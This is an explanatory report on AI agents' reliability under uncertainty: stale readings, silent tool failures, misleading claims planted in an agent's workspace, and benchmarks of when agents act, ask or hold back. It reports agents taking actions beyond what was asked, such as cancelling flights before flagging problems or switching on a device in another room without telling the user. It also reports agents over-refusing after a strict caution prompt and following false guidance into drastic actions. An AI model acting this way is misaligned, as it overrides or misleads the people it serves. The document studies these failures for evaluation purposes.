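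The formula is only a rough guide. Real greenhouses warm up in the morning and cool in the evening, so their crossings are not random in this way. The calculation also leaves out the displayed temperature, although a greenhouse at 38 °C will usually stay above the threshold longer than one at 30.2 °C.

Even the newest reading is slightly old by the time the agent acts on it. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that an agent normally assumes nothing has changed during it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the gap can last several seconds or more in agents that operate a web browser, because the model has to interpret the page before it chooses an action. In the greenhouse, a 20-second delay lowers the probability by less than 0.3 percentage points. A delay can matter much more on a web page, especially if an attacker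 changes the page during the gap, because that change doesn't happen at random. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes that the agent check for relevant changes immediately before it acts. This shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because browsers offer no single step that both checks and acts.

### Whether agents notice that time has passed

An agent can discount an old reading only if it takes the elapsed time into account. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a follow-up question. The subjects ranged from archival records, which hardly change, to stock prices. Each conversation had three versions with different gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should call the tool again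 or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions for which the judges had a clear preference.

A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when people wanted a direct answer. An agent that guesses scores 50%, as does one that always calls the tool. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This is expected, because two versions that differ only in the time gap are then identical texts, so a model cannot tell them apart.

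With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most called tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they did not, so the timestamps did not make them much better at judging when to check. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough clock. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of the Qwen3 models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

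These scores measure agreement with people's preferences, and people can be wrong about how fast something changes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and separated finding out the time from acting on it, which the first study had combined.

In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant notes that the user should fast beforehand. The user returns to the same conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant has a clock tool, so it can tell that the appointment date has passed and should stop giving advice on preparing for it. It should not assume that the user did or didn't go, because its notes don't record this.

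When the question did not include the date, the four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 cases, so finding out the time was not their main difficulty. But in 42 of the 92 resolved answers where an agent had called the clock after the appointment date, the agent still treated the appointment as upcoming. Su and colleagues also examined 346 answers with visible reasoning, including some in which the agent had received the date without asking. In 116 of the 346, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed and then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway.

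The researchers also varied how much of the work the agent had to do itself. The table compares matched cases and shows the answers that treated the past appointment as upcoming.

| What the harness or user supplied | Agent had to call the clock | With this information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The result of a clock call | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
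| Both dates, and whether the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The last row seems to conflict with a result from Cheng and colleagues, who told their models how much time had elapsed and saw little improvement. But a model given the elapsed time still has to judge whether the old result is likely to hold. Su and colleagues' statement left nothing to judge, because an appointment date has either passed or not. The greenhouse is closer to Cheng and colleagues' case. A harness can easily add "this reading is five hours old", but someone also has to tell the model that the temperature usually crosses 30 °C within two hours.

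DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the past appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers after calling the clock, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21, so the failure is not inherent to language models. The test also prompted the failure to some degree, because the notes included a plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow, which some agents repeated almost word for word. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese. A language model scored the answers, though a second one agreed with it in most cases.

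Telling the agents that the date had passed may have led to a different mistake, which was to assume that the user had gone to the appointment when nobody had told them so. Of their 189 answers, 102 used words associated with having completed the appointment. The word search used for this count also picked up cautious phrasings, so the number of unfounded assumptions was probably lower. A greenhouse agent would make the same mistake if it learned that its reading was five hours old and concluded that the greenhouse must have cooled.

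Some observations expire at a definite time instead of losing value gradually. For example, a web service may issue a link that works for ten minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks with such items under a simulated clock. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77 of 99 attempts. Most tasks tested both timing and the ability to copy the items exactly, so the score doesn't show how many failures were due to timing alone. Telling GPT-5.1 what had gone wrong and letting it retry some of its failures did not help with the timing errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that services should state expiry times in a form that software can read, which would let a harness reject an expired link without relying on the model.

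### Tools that fail without an error message

A timestamp does not help if the value was wrong from the start. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools and 327 tasks. An agent has to search for suitable tools and pass the result of one to the next, for instance to get from a customer's name to the status of a refund.

The researchers blocked some of the tools an agent needed, always leaving at least one other way to finish the task. They replaced each blocked tool with one of three substitutes. The first returned an explicit error. The second looked like the right tool but returned a wrong value, such as "tuna" for a refund's status. The third did something related, such as looking up the status of the order instead of the refund.

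All four models compared were least accurate when tools silently returned wrong values. The agents used such a value in a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, in 75.5%. The agents never used an explicit error message this way, but few would be expected to, since text such as "endpoint unavailable" is plainly not an order number. After an error message, some agents still searched for tools that needed the missing result.

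The best-known figure from *PlanBench-XL* is a fall in GPT-5.4's accuracy from 51.9% on unblocked tasks to 11.4% on tasks in which only the longest route to the answer remained. The fall therefore mostly reflects how badly the model plans a detour, and it does not measure silent failures.

One wrong value can make every later step wrong without causing an error, because each later call is still valid in form and returns a result. In the greenhouse, an agent might request the identifier for the inside thermometer and receive the one for the boiler room. Every later reading would be correct for the boiler room, and the log would show no sign of failure.

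### False claims that the agent could have checked

Agents in *PlanBench-XL* had to notice on their own that a value made no sense. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested agents that could get better evidence. Its framework, EnvTrustBench, gives an agent an ordinary task, a misleading claim and a way to find out that the claim is false.

In one scenario, the agent has to choose which backup to restore. The request, the list of backups and the safety rules all support restoring the current one, but a guidance note claims that it is incomplete and recommends an older one. In another, the agent diagnoses a poor network connection. Service records show that retrying the connection a few times is enough, but a recovery guide claims that the agent must restart the network interface. Sheng and colleagues say an agent ends on the "false path" if it accepts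 the claim and records the wrong decision.

The study built 55 cases from 11 scenarios and ran each case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Of the 3,850 runs, 3,206 (83.3%) ended on the false path. The table gives the average for seven combinations, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Harness | Runs on the false path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 55.3% |
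| Qwen3.6-Plus | Codex | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | OpenClaw | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 96.4% |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. They base this on three harnesses whose averages across the same three models were within five points of each other. But Qwen3.6-Plus ran in all five harnesses, and its rate was 22 points lower in Codex than in OpenClaw. The harness can therefore make a considerable difference, at least for some models.

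Sheng and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test. The 83.3% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, partly because every case in the benchmark contains a misleading claim. If only one task in 200 contained one, an agent that believed 83.3% of such claims would go wrong for this reason in about 0.4% of its tasks.

Another reason is that Sheng and colleagues wrote the cases for each scenario in five rounds, and after each round the framework used a summary of the agents' runs to guide the next case. Suppose there are ten ways to word a false claim about the thermometer, and the agent believes two of them. The agent fails 20% of the time if the wording is chosen at random, but its failure rate can approach 100% if a search keeps returning to the wordings it believed, even though the agent has not changed. Sheng and colleagues do not say how much the feedback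 raised the rate, so nobody can correct for it.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because five runs of the same case by 14 similar systems are not 70 independent pieces of evidence, and the cases come from only 11 scenarios. The results still show that current agents, using models from several companies, can accept a false claim even when they have the means to refute it.

It is reasonable for an agent to act on a release note or error report that nothing contradicts. People do this all the time, and an agent that investigated every sentence would never finish. But in these cases the agent's own workspace contained evidence against the claim, and following the false claim often meant taking the more drastic action, such as restarting a network interface or replacing a password. An agent can check the current records before taking such an action without distrusting everything it reads.

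### How engineers check a sensor

Engineers have long dealt with instruments that give a wrong value without reporting an error. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, distinguishes several kinds of fault by the pattern each leaves in the readings. The table applies these categories to the greenhouse.

| Fault | Readings | A check that can reveal it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
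| Outlier or spike | 21, 21, 58, 21 °C | Limits on the value and on how fast it changes | The false value is a plausible one |
| Stuck value | 21.0 °C all day | A minimum amount of variation | The fault has only just begun |
| Heavy noise | 18, 25, 19, 26 °C | A maximum amount of variation | The noise is no larger than ordinary changes |
| Drift | A further 0.1 °C too low each day | Comparison with another instrument | Both instruments drift together |

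The simplest of these is the *range check*, which rejects a value outside fixed limits. A temperature of 300 °C is impossible inside a greenhouse, so software can discard that reading without knowing the true temperature. *Tureis* describes how the limits can also depend on recent readings or neighbouring sensors. A range check cannot catch a false reading of 34 °C from a probe in the sun, because greenhouses do reach 34 °C.

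An agent's own actions can hide a fault. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) cites work on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop masks signs of a faulty sensor. Suppose the greenhouse thermometer reads 3 °C too low and the agent opens the vent whenever the reading passes 30 °C. The vent then keeps the air near 33 °C, but the logged readings never get much above 30 °C, and better temperature control makes them look more normal.

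Engineers use *redundancy*, measuring the same thing more than once, to catch values that are plausible but false. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, software can take a majority vote or use the middle reading. If the three show 27.1, 27.4 and 34.0 °C because the third is in the sun, the middle reading is still 27.4 °C.

Voting works well if the instruments fail independently. Suppose each of three thermometers is on the wrong side of 30 °C 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with probability

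$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

Now suppose the afternoon sun also falls on all three probes 1% of the time and makes them all wrong together, which is called a *common-cause fault*. The majority is then wrong about 1.7% of the time. With seven probes, independent faults almost never make the majority wrong, but the total error rate stays just above 1%. Adding more identical probes on the same wall cannot bring it below 1%. A different kind of evidence might, such as a thermometer in the shade or a person in the greenhouse.

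### A single sensor and an impossible altitude

The Boeing 737 MAX had redundant sensors, but its automatic system MCAS did not use the redundancy. MCAS pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS read only one at a time. In October 2018, a 737 MAX operating as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that the sensor MCAS was reading had a calibration error of about 21 degrees, dating from an earlier repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading, while the sensor on the other side worked.

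Comparing the two sensors would have been enough, even though it could not have shown which one was right, because MCAS did not have to act. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and leave MCAS off when they disagree. Two instruments can therefore be enough if the system can safely do nothing, but it needs three if it has to keep acting on a value.

The European Space Agency's lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016 for a different reason. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* summarises the independent inquiry's findings. After the parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than expected, and briefly faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. The software then made a large error in estimating which way the lander was pointing. When it combined this estimate with the radar measurements, it calculated that the lander was below the ground.

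A correct distance measurement can produce an impossible height. If a radar measures a distance $d$ to flat ground along a beam at an angle $\theta$ from straight down, the height is $d\cos\theta$. If the software's estimate of $\theta$ is more than 90 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is negative, and so is the calculated height.

The lander was in fact about 3.7 kilometres up. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the negative altitude immediately satisfied the software's condition for switching off the engines. The engines fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander hit the surface at about 540 km/h. It had already switched on the systems it was to use on the ground.

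The software exactly followed a conditional instruction, "shut down the engines if the lander is low enough". A range check could have caught the error, since a lander cannot be underground and still falling. The BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry believed the lander could have landed safely with other checks in place. Testing each instrument separately would probably not have revealed the problem. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the inquiry found the measured rotation was real and the radar seemed to have worked. A second inertial unit of the same type would probably have reached its limit at the same moment.

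### Applying these checks to language models

Range checks carry over most directly, because a harness can apply them in ordinary code before a tool result reaches the model. A list of permitted refund statuses would have stopped "tuna", but not "refund pending" for a refund that the shop had already paid. A harness can also attach an age to every reading and reject any that is too old, without relying on the model to check the time.

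Redundant sources help an agent only if they can fail separately. If an agent checks one broken thermometer three times, it can get the same wrong reading each time. Similarly, if three language models read the same log and vote on whether the greenhouse is hot, a stuck reading in that log would mislead all of them. Voting can correct mistakes that the models make independently, such as misreading a number. But this benefit may be smaller than the voting formula suggests, because repeated attempts by one model often fail on the same tasks, as GPT-5's did in the car-assistant tests.

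Other parts of the engineering approach fit written claims less well. A manufacturer can test a thermometer in a laboratory and state how often it is wrong by more than a degree, but nobody can do this for the sentence "this backup is incomplete", because its reliability depends on who wrote it, when and why. Such a sentence also has no range of permitted values. The agent needs to know where a claim came from and whether its author is entitled to decide the matter. Sheng and colleagues inspected the source code of four open harnesses and found that all could hold back certain actions for approval, but none could force the agent to confirm a claim before relying on it.

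A written rule is also less reliable in a language model than in a control program. Schiaparelli's software would have made the same error every time it received the same measurements, so engineers could find the missing check and add it. Su and colleagues' agents, by contrast, often reasoned correctly that the appointment had passed but did not act on that conclusion. When the researchers repeated 48 test cases, the verdict on whether the agent treated the appointment as upcoming stayed the same in only 35.

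A model can sometimes detect a problem that nobody wrote a check for. In one of Sheng and colleagues' cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead, and it found a downloaded script that supposedly contained the latest decision. Running the script would have overwritten the agent's decision file. The model read the script without running it, worked out what it would do, compared the supposed decision with the current approval records, and kept the migration on hold in all five runs. In the scenario about choosing the source for a billing report, the same model in the same harness accepted a false claim in every run.

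## Whether to act, check, ask or wait when a condition is unknown

An agent whose last reading was 31.4 °C half an hour ago might be 80% sure that the greenhouse is still above 30 °C. The grower's instruction doesn't specify what to do at that level of confidence.

### Conditions with three values

An agent that cannot observe everything may find that the condition in "if X, do Y" is true, false or unknown. People who write instructions usually say what to do if the condition is true, leave the reader to infer what to do if it is false, and forget that it may be unknown. The agent then has to treat the unknown condition as true or as false, often without anyone having decided which is safer.

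SQL, the standard language for querying databases, treats unknown conditions differently to suit different purposes. Comparing a missing number with anything gives the truth value "unknown". A search for all greenhouses above 30 °C leaves out a greenhouse with no reading, so "unknown" has the same effect as "false". But a rule that no temperature may exceed 60 °C still allows an entry with no temperature, so here "unknown" has the same effect as "true".

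Some conditions have several parts. Suppose the agent should open the vent if it is above 30 °C inside and there is no frost outside. In the three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, an "and" statement is false if any part is false, even if another part is unknown. An agent that knows there is frost can therefore leave the vent shut without reading the inside thermometer. If it knows there is no frost, the decision depends only on the inside temperature, so it should check that.

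A grower who wanted to cover all three values could write: "Read the thermometer. Open the vent if it shows more than 30 °C. If you get no reading, call me, and leave the vent shut until I answer." Whether this is a good instruction depends on how much harm each mistake does and on whether a call is worth the interruption.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that opening the vent when the greenhouse is not hot costs 100, that leaving it shut when the greenhouse is hot costs 40, and that the right choice costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability that it is hot, the expected losses are

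$$L_{\text{open}} = 100\,(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{shut}} = 40\,p.$$

At $p = 0.80$, opening the vent has an expected loss of 20 and leaving it shut has one of 32, so an agent that had to decide at once should open it. If the agent can first take a reliable reading that adds a loss of 1, it will always choose correctly and lose only that 1. The *value of information* is how much a check lowers the expected loss, before counting the loss from the check itself. Here it is 20, far more than the 1 lost by checking, so the check is well worth making.

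The check pays as long as it costs less than both alternatives. It beats leaving the vent shut when $40p$ is more than 1, and it beats opening the vent when $100(1-p)$ is more than 1. The agent should therefore check whenever the probability is between 0.025 and 0.99. If only a person can tell whether it is hot, and interrupting that person costs 5, asking pays between 0.125 and 0.95. In general, for a reliable check that costs $c$, where wrongly opening costs $A$ and wrongly staying shut costs $B$, the range is

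$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{A}.$$

An agent that can neither check nor ask should open the vent only if $p$ is above 100/140, or about 0.71. At that probability both choices have an expected loss of 28.6. The better choice never has a higher expected loss than that, so a check that adds more than 28.6 to the loss is never worthwhile.

An irreversible action raises the upper limit. On a frosty night, opening the vent by mistake might kill all the seedlings and cost 2,000. A reliable check is then worthwhile up to a probability of 0.9995, so an agent that is 99.5% sure should check, whereas at the original costs it should have opened the vent without checking. The lower limit stays at 0.025 because it depends only on the costs of checking and of missing the heat.

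An unreliable check narrows the range of probabilities in which checking is worthwhile, at both ends. The thermometer from the earlier example shows more than 30 °C on 95% of occasions when the greenhouse is hot and on 10% when it is cool. With the original losses, an agent that follows this reading loses an average of 2 when the greenhouse is hot and 10 when it is cool, plus 1 for the check. At $p = 0.80$ its average loss is 4.6, still much less than the 20 it would lose by acting without checking.

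| Check | Cost of wrongly opening | Pays above | Pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable reading, cost 1 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| Reliable person, cost 5 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.95 |
| Reliable reading, cost 1 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.9995 |
| Imperfect thermometer, cost 1 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Imperfect thermometer, cost 1 | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.998 |

On the frosty night, an agent that is 80% sure gains nothing from one reading of the imperfect thermometer, because it would leave the vent shut whatever the result. A result above 30 °C would raise its belief to 97.4%, but with so much at stake it should open the vent only above 98%. Asking the grower is then the best option, with a loss of 5 compared with an expected loss of 32 for leaving the vent shut.

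Waiting can also be a form of checking. If a new reliable reading will arrive by itself in ten minutes, and ten more minutes of heat would cause a loss of 5, waiting has an expected loss of $5p$, or 4 when $p$ is 80%, which is slightly less than the expected loss from asking. But if the reading never arrives, the agent has in effect left the vent shut.

All these limits assume the agent's probability is right. An overconfident agent might claim 99.5% when the true probability is 80%. With the original numbers, it would skip the check, expecting to lose 0.5 on average when it would actually lose 20. Always reading a reliable thermometer avoids this problem. The loss is then 1 per decision, which is never more than 1 worse than the best choice, however badly calibrated the agent is. Judging probabilities precisely matters mainly when a check is burdensome or unreliable.

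### How often agents hold back when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not go ahead. Its benchmark consists of 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data means it should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

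In about half of the pairs, the task is to change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a program searched the log for the critical actions, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's final reply was a refusal or a question. To pass a task in which it should hold back, the agent had to take none of the critical actions and tell the user about the problem. The other pairs require only a report, so only the reply counted.

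Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score of the 17 models, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should hold back.

The two leading models got their scores in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those where it should hold back. Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0% respectively, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed more tasks than its predecessor V3.2 but got worse at holding back, which it did correctly on 43% of tasks, down from 52%.

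Small differences in these scores mean little. Each model attempted each task once, so the paired score is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, the result changed on 16% of the tasks where it should hold back.

It is also unclear how close to 100% anyone could score, because no people took the test. In a sample of 100 pairs, three annotators rated between 94% and 98% as well designed. But in one of the study's examples of a contradictory request, a user who will travel to Paris on 20 April asks for a flight leaving Paris that day. Such a trip is unusual but possible, so an assistant that booked the flight would not clearly be wrong.

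### Which gaps agents miss

Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons for holding back into eight types. The table gives an example of each type and its paired scores from their results, averaged over the 17 models.

| Reason to hold back | Example | Average paired score |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | Convert a file, with tools that can only read it | 67% |
| Necessary tool fails | One step of a task always returns an error | 56% |
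| Risk found on the way | Files to delete carry the label "do not delete" | 55% |
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 36% |
| Contradictory request | The Paris flight | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar shows 3 pm | 28% |

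The kind of gap mattered more than whether it was visible from the start. Models did best when the gap was the lack of a working tool, perhaps because an error message or a short list of tools is hard to misread. To notice conflicting evidence, an agent has to compare two statements that each look fine alone. This suggests that a thermometer that gives no reading is less dangerous for the greenhouse agent than two thermometers showing 34 °C and 24 °C.

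In three of the eight types (a failing tool, conflicting evidence and a risk found on the way), the reason to stop appears only in a tool result. Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of the failures, the agent had received that result and went ahead anyway. In 23%, the result never came up during the run, and in the other 3%, the agent acted before seeing it. This resembles the ALFWorld failures described earlier, in which agents mostly acted against information already in their context.

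The calculation for the vent assumed that the agent would act on what it learned. The 17 models proceeded after receiving the warning sign at rates ranging from 29% for Opus 4.7 to 62% for MiniMax M2.5. If the greenhouse agent ignored 29% of the readings that should keep the vent shut, its expected loss at $p = 0.80$ with a perfect thermometer would rise from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 0.29 × 100 = 6.8. A better thermometer could not reduce the added loss, because it comes from ignoring correct readings.

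### Care before an action, and refusals after it

An agent that took the consequences into account would be more careful before changing something than before writing a report. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this in the models' replies. In tasks where the models should have held back, they refused or asked a question 63.0% of the time when the task was to change something and 62.0% of the time when it was to write a report. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task was to change something.

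Agents held back from the critical action more often than they told the user about the problem. In 17.8% of all runs in which they should have held back, they did not take the critical action but also did not mention the problem. These runs all come from state-changing tasks, because the other tasks have no critical action. On state-changing tasks, agents held back silently in about 36% of runs, held back correctly in 58.5%, and took a critical action in only about 6%.

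This weakens the conclusion that agents take no extra care, though in some cases they held back only because the tool they needed was missing or broken. If silently holding back counted as a success, the best paired score would rise to 74.7%.

Agents acted first and refused or raised the problem afterwards in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have held back. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. OpenAI's models accounted for 59 of the 115 runs. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of its runs on state-changing tasks, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

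In the greenhouse, an agent could open the vent and then report that it could not confirm the temperature. The report would be true, but the grower might conclude from it that the vent was still shut. A test that covers only the agent's final reply would count this as a success. A checkpoint in the harness would prevent the error by blocking the action until a temperature check passes.

### Asking, requesting access or declining

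The benchmark treats a question and a refusal as equally correct, but they are not equally useful. If the grower said "open the vent if it gets too warm", the agent can ask what counts as too warm. If the thermometer requires a password, the agent can ask for it. If the grower wants last Tuesday's temperature and nobody recorded it, the agent can only decline.

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tested whether a model can tell these situations apart. The study has eight families of tasks, each in four versions. In one family, the model receives a table of gross and net revenue for the first three quarters of a year.

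| Request | What is missing | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State the net revenue for the second quarter | Nothing | Answer |
| State the revenue for the second quarter | Whether the user means gross or net | Ask the user |
| Change a figure in the spreadsheet | Access to the spreadsheet | Request access |
| State fourth-quarter revenue from the table alone | Any evidence, with no questions allowed | Decline |

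Unlu gave one model all 32 tasks under four prompts. The table shows what the model did on the 24 tasks in which something was missing.

| Prompt | Answered anyway | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 10 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| List of the four responses | 2 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| The list, plus a confidence from 0 to 100 | 0 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| The list, plus a checklist of what might be missing | 2 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

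When the model had to state its confidence, it stopped answering tasks it could not complete, but it often declined when it should have asked a question or requested access. It was right on all eight tasks in which it should decline and on only six of the other 16. An agent cannot choose the best response from a probability alone, because the choice also depends on which checks are available and how much time or effort they take. An agent that is 80% sure a temperature condition is met should read the thermometer if it works, request the password if it is locked, and ask the grower if there isn't one.

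These numbers are weak evidence about what agents would do in practice. The model responded in a session that also contained the correct answers, so Unlu describes the results with listed options as upper bounds. The sample is small, and the study doesn't name the model. Replies to the ordinary prompt were classified by keyword matching, so one that merely mentioned a "dashboard" could count as a request for access.

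Unlu also removed both the checklist's question about evidence and the option to decline. The model then answered nine of the 24 incomplete tasks, up from two. Unlu concludes that the question is necessary, but this experiment can't show that, because a model that isn't allowed to decline will get those tasks wrong with or without the question. The result does suggest that a model that can't decline will tend to answer.

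### Absent devices and timed conditions in smart homes

Many home automation instructions say "if X, do Y", and some depend on devices that the home doesn't have. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in a simulated home where devices gradually change the temperature, humidity, light and air quality. Half of its 600 requests are impossible, because the device does not exist in that room, is already running at full power, or could not meet the times the user gave. The agent has to discover and explain this. For possible requests, it must also have made certain checks, such as looking up which devices the room contains, so a lucky guess does not count.

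The table gives success rates, in per cent, for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-5.1, which reasons in writing before it acts.

| Request | GPT-4.1: possible | GPT-4.1: impossible | GPT-5.1: possible | GPT-5.1: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or a setting | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 |
| Respond to a complaint ("it feels sticky") | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 |
| Set a named device | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| Act at a given time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 |
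| Act when a device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 |
| Make two devices finish together | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 |

GPT-4.1 usually noticed when a device it was asked to set did not exist, but it rarely noticed when a requested time was impossible. GPT-5.1 did far better on requests with a single future time. Noticing a problem did not always lead to telling the user about it. When a user asked for a warmer kitchen and the kitchen had no heat pump, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room instead of telling the user.

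Timed conditions add a difficulty missing from the greenhouse example. In "turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes", the condition is false now and will become true later, so the agent can't verify it when it receives the instruction. It has to read the remaining time, calculate when the dishwasher will finish, and schedule a command for that moment. The scheduling tool confirms only that it has registered the command, and the agent receives no error message if the command later fails.

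Seo and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to review its schedules before and after they ran. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures on requests tied to one device finishing, and from none on requests to make two devices finish together. When the simulator sent it a message that a command had failed, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. As with the missing images, an explicit message helped far more than leaving the model to notice the problem. A real home may have no way to send such messages, so Seo and colleagues treat the higher figures as an upper limit.

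The greenhouse agent would face the same problem if it scheduled the vent to open at two o'clock because it expected the temperature to pass 30 °C by then. It would be safer for the agent to schedule a thermometer reading for two o'clock and decide then whether to open the vent.

Other smart-home benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. HomeBench is much larger and includes invalid instructions, but it compares the agent's commands with a fixed answer and does not simulate how the home changes. *SMH-Bench* (2026) has 1,100 items that test, among other things, whether the agent needs to ask for clarification, how it handles spoken corrections, and whether it remembers personal preferences.

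### Holding back too often

The simplest way to make an agent more cautious is to instruct it to be. Liu and colleagues added a strict paragraph to the instructions of three models, telling them to check that each request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask if it was not. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Model | Added paragraph | Should act | Should hold back | Both tasks of a pair |
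|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 85 | 75 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 87 | 43 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 88 | 67 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76 | 79 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56 | 93 | 51 |

The paragraph greatly improved the two models that had held back too rarely, but it made Opus 4.7 worse overall. Opus had already refused or asked a question on 18.8% of the tasks it should have carried out, and the paragraph raised this to 40.7%.

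To find out why, Liu and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of tasks on which the agent rightly holds back, $F$ the share on which it wrongly does so, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A higher $d'$ means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of task apart, and a higher $c$ means it leans more towards acting. For Opus, the paragraph lowered $c$ from 0.01 to −0.65 but barely changed $d'$, which went from 1.73 to 1.77. The model acted less often on both kinds of task without getting much better at telling them apart. For Gemini 3 Flash, $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the paragraph also helped it tell the tasks apart. The paragraph's wording may have helped, because Liu and colleagues wrote it with the eight types of gap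 in mind.

The paired score gives equal weight to tasks that call for holding back and tasks that don't, but in ordinary use most requests don't. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests call for holding back. At the measured rates, the paragraph would prevent about seven of Opus's mistakes on those 50 but make it fail on about 187 more of the other 950. That is about 27 more failed tasks for each mistake prevented, compared with about four for Gemini 3 Flash. The paragraph could still be worthwhile for Opus if the prevented mistakes included deleting a live database, but not if they were mostly misfiled emails.

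### Confirmation requests in the San Francisco power cut

Asking a person can also fail when many agents ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

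Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation before they proceed. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than usual and created a backlog. In some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

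The greenhouse calculation used a fixed cost of 5 for asking a person, but when requests queue, that cost rises with each one. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. If the delay raised the greenhouse agent's cost of asking above 28.6, the agent should stop asking, whatever probability it assigns to the condition. A stopped car also blocks the vehicles behind it, and a calculation for one car would leave out their delay.

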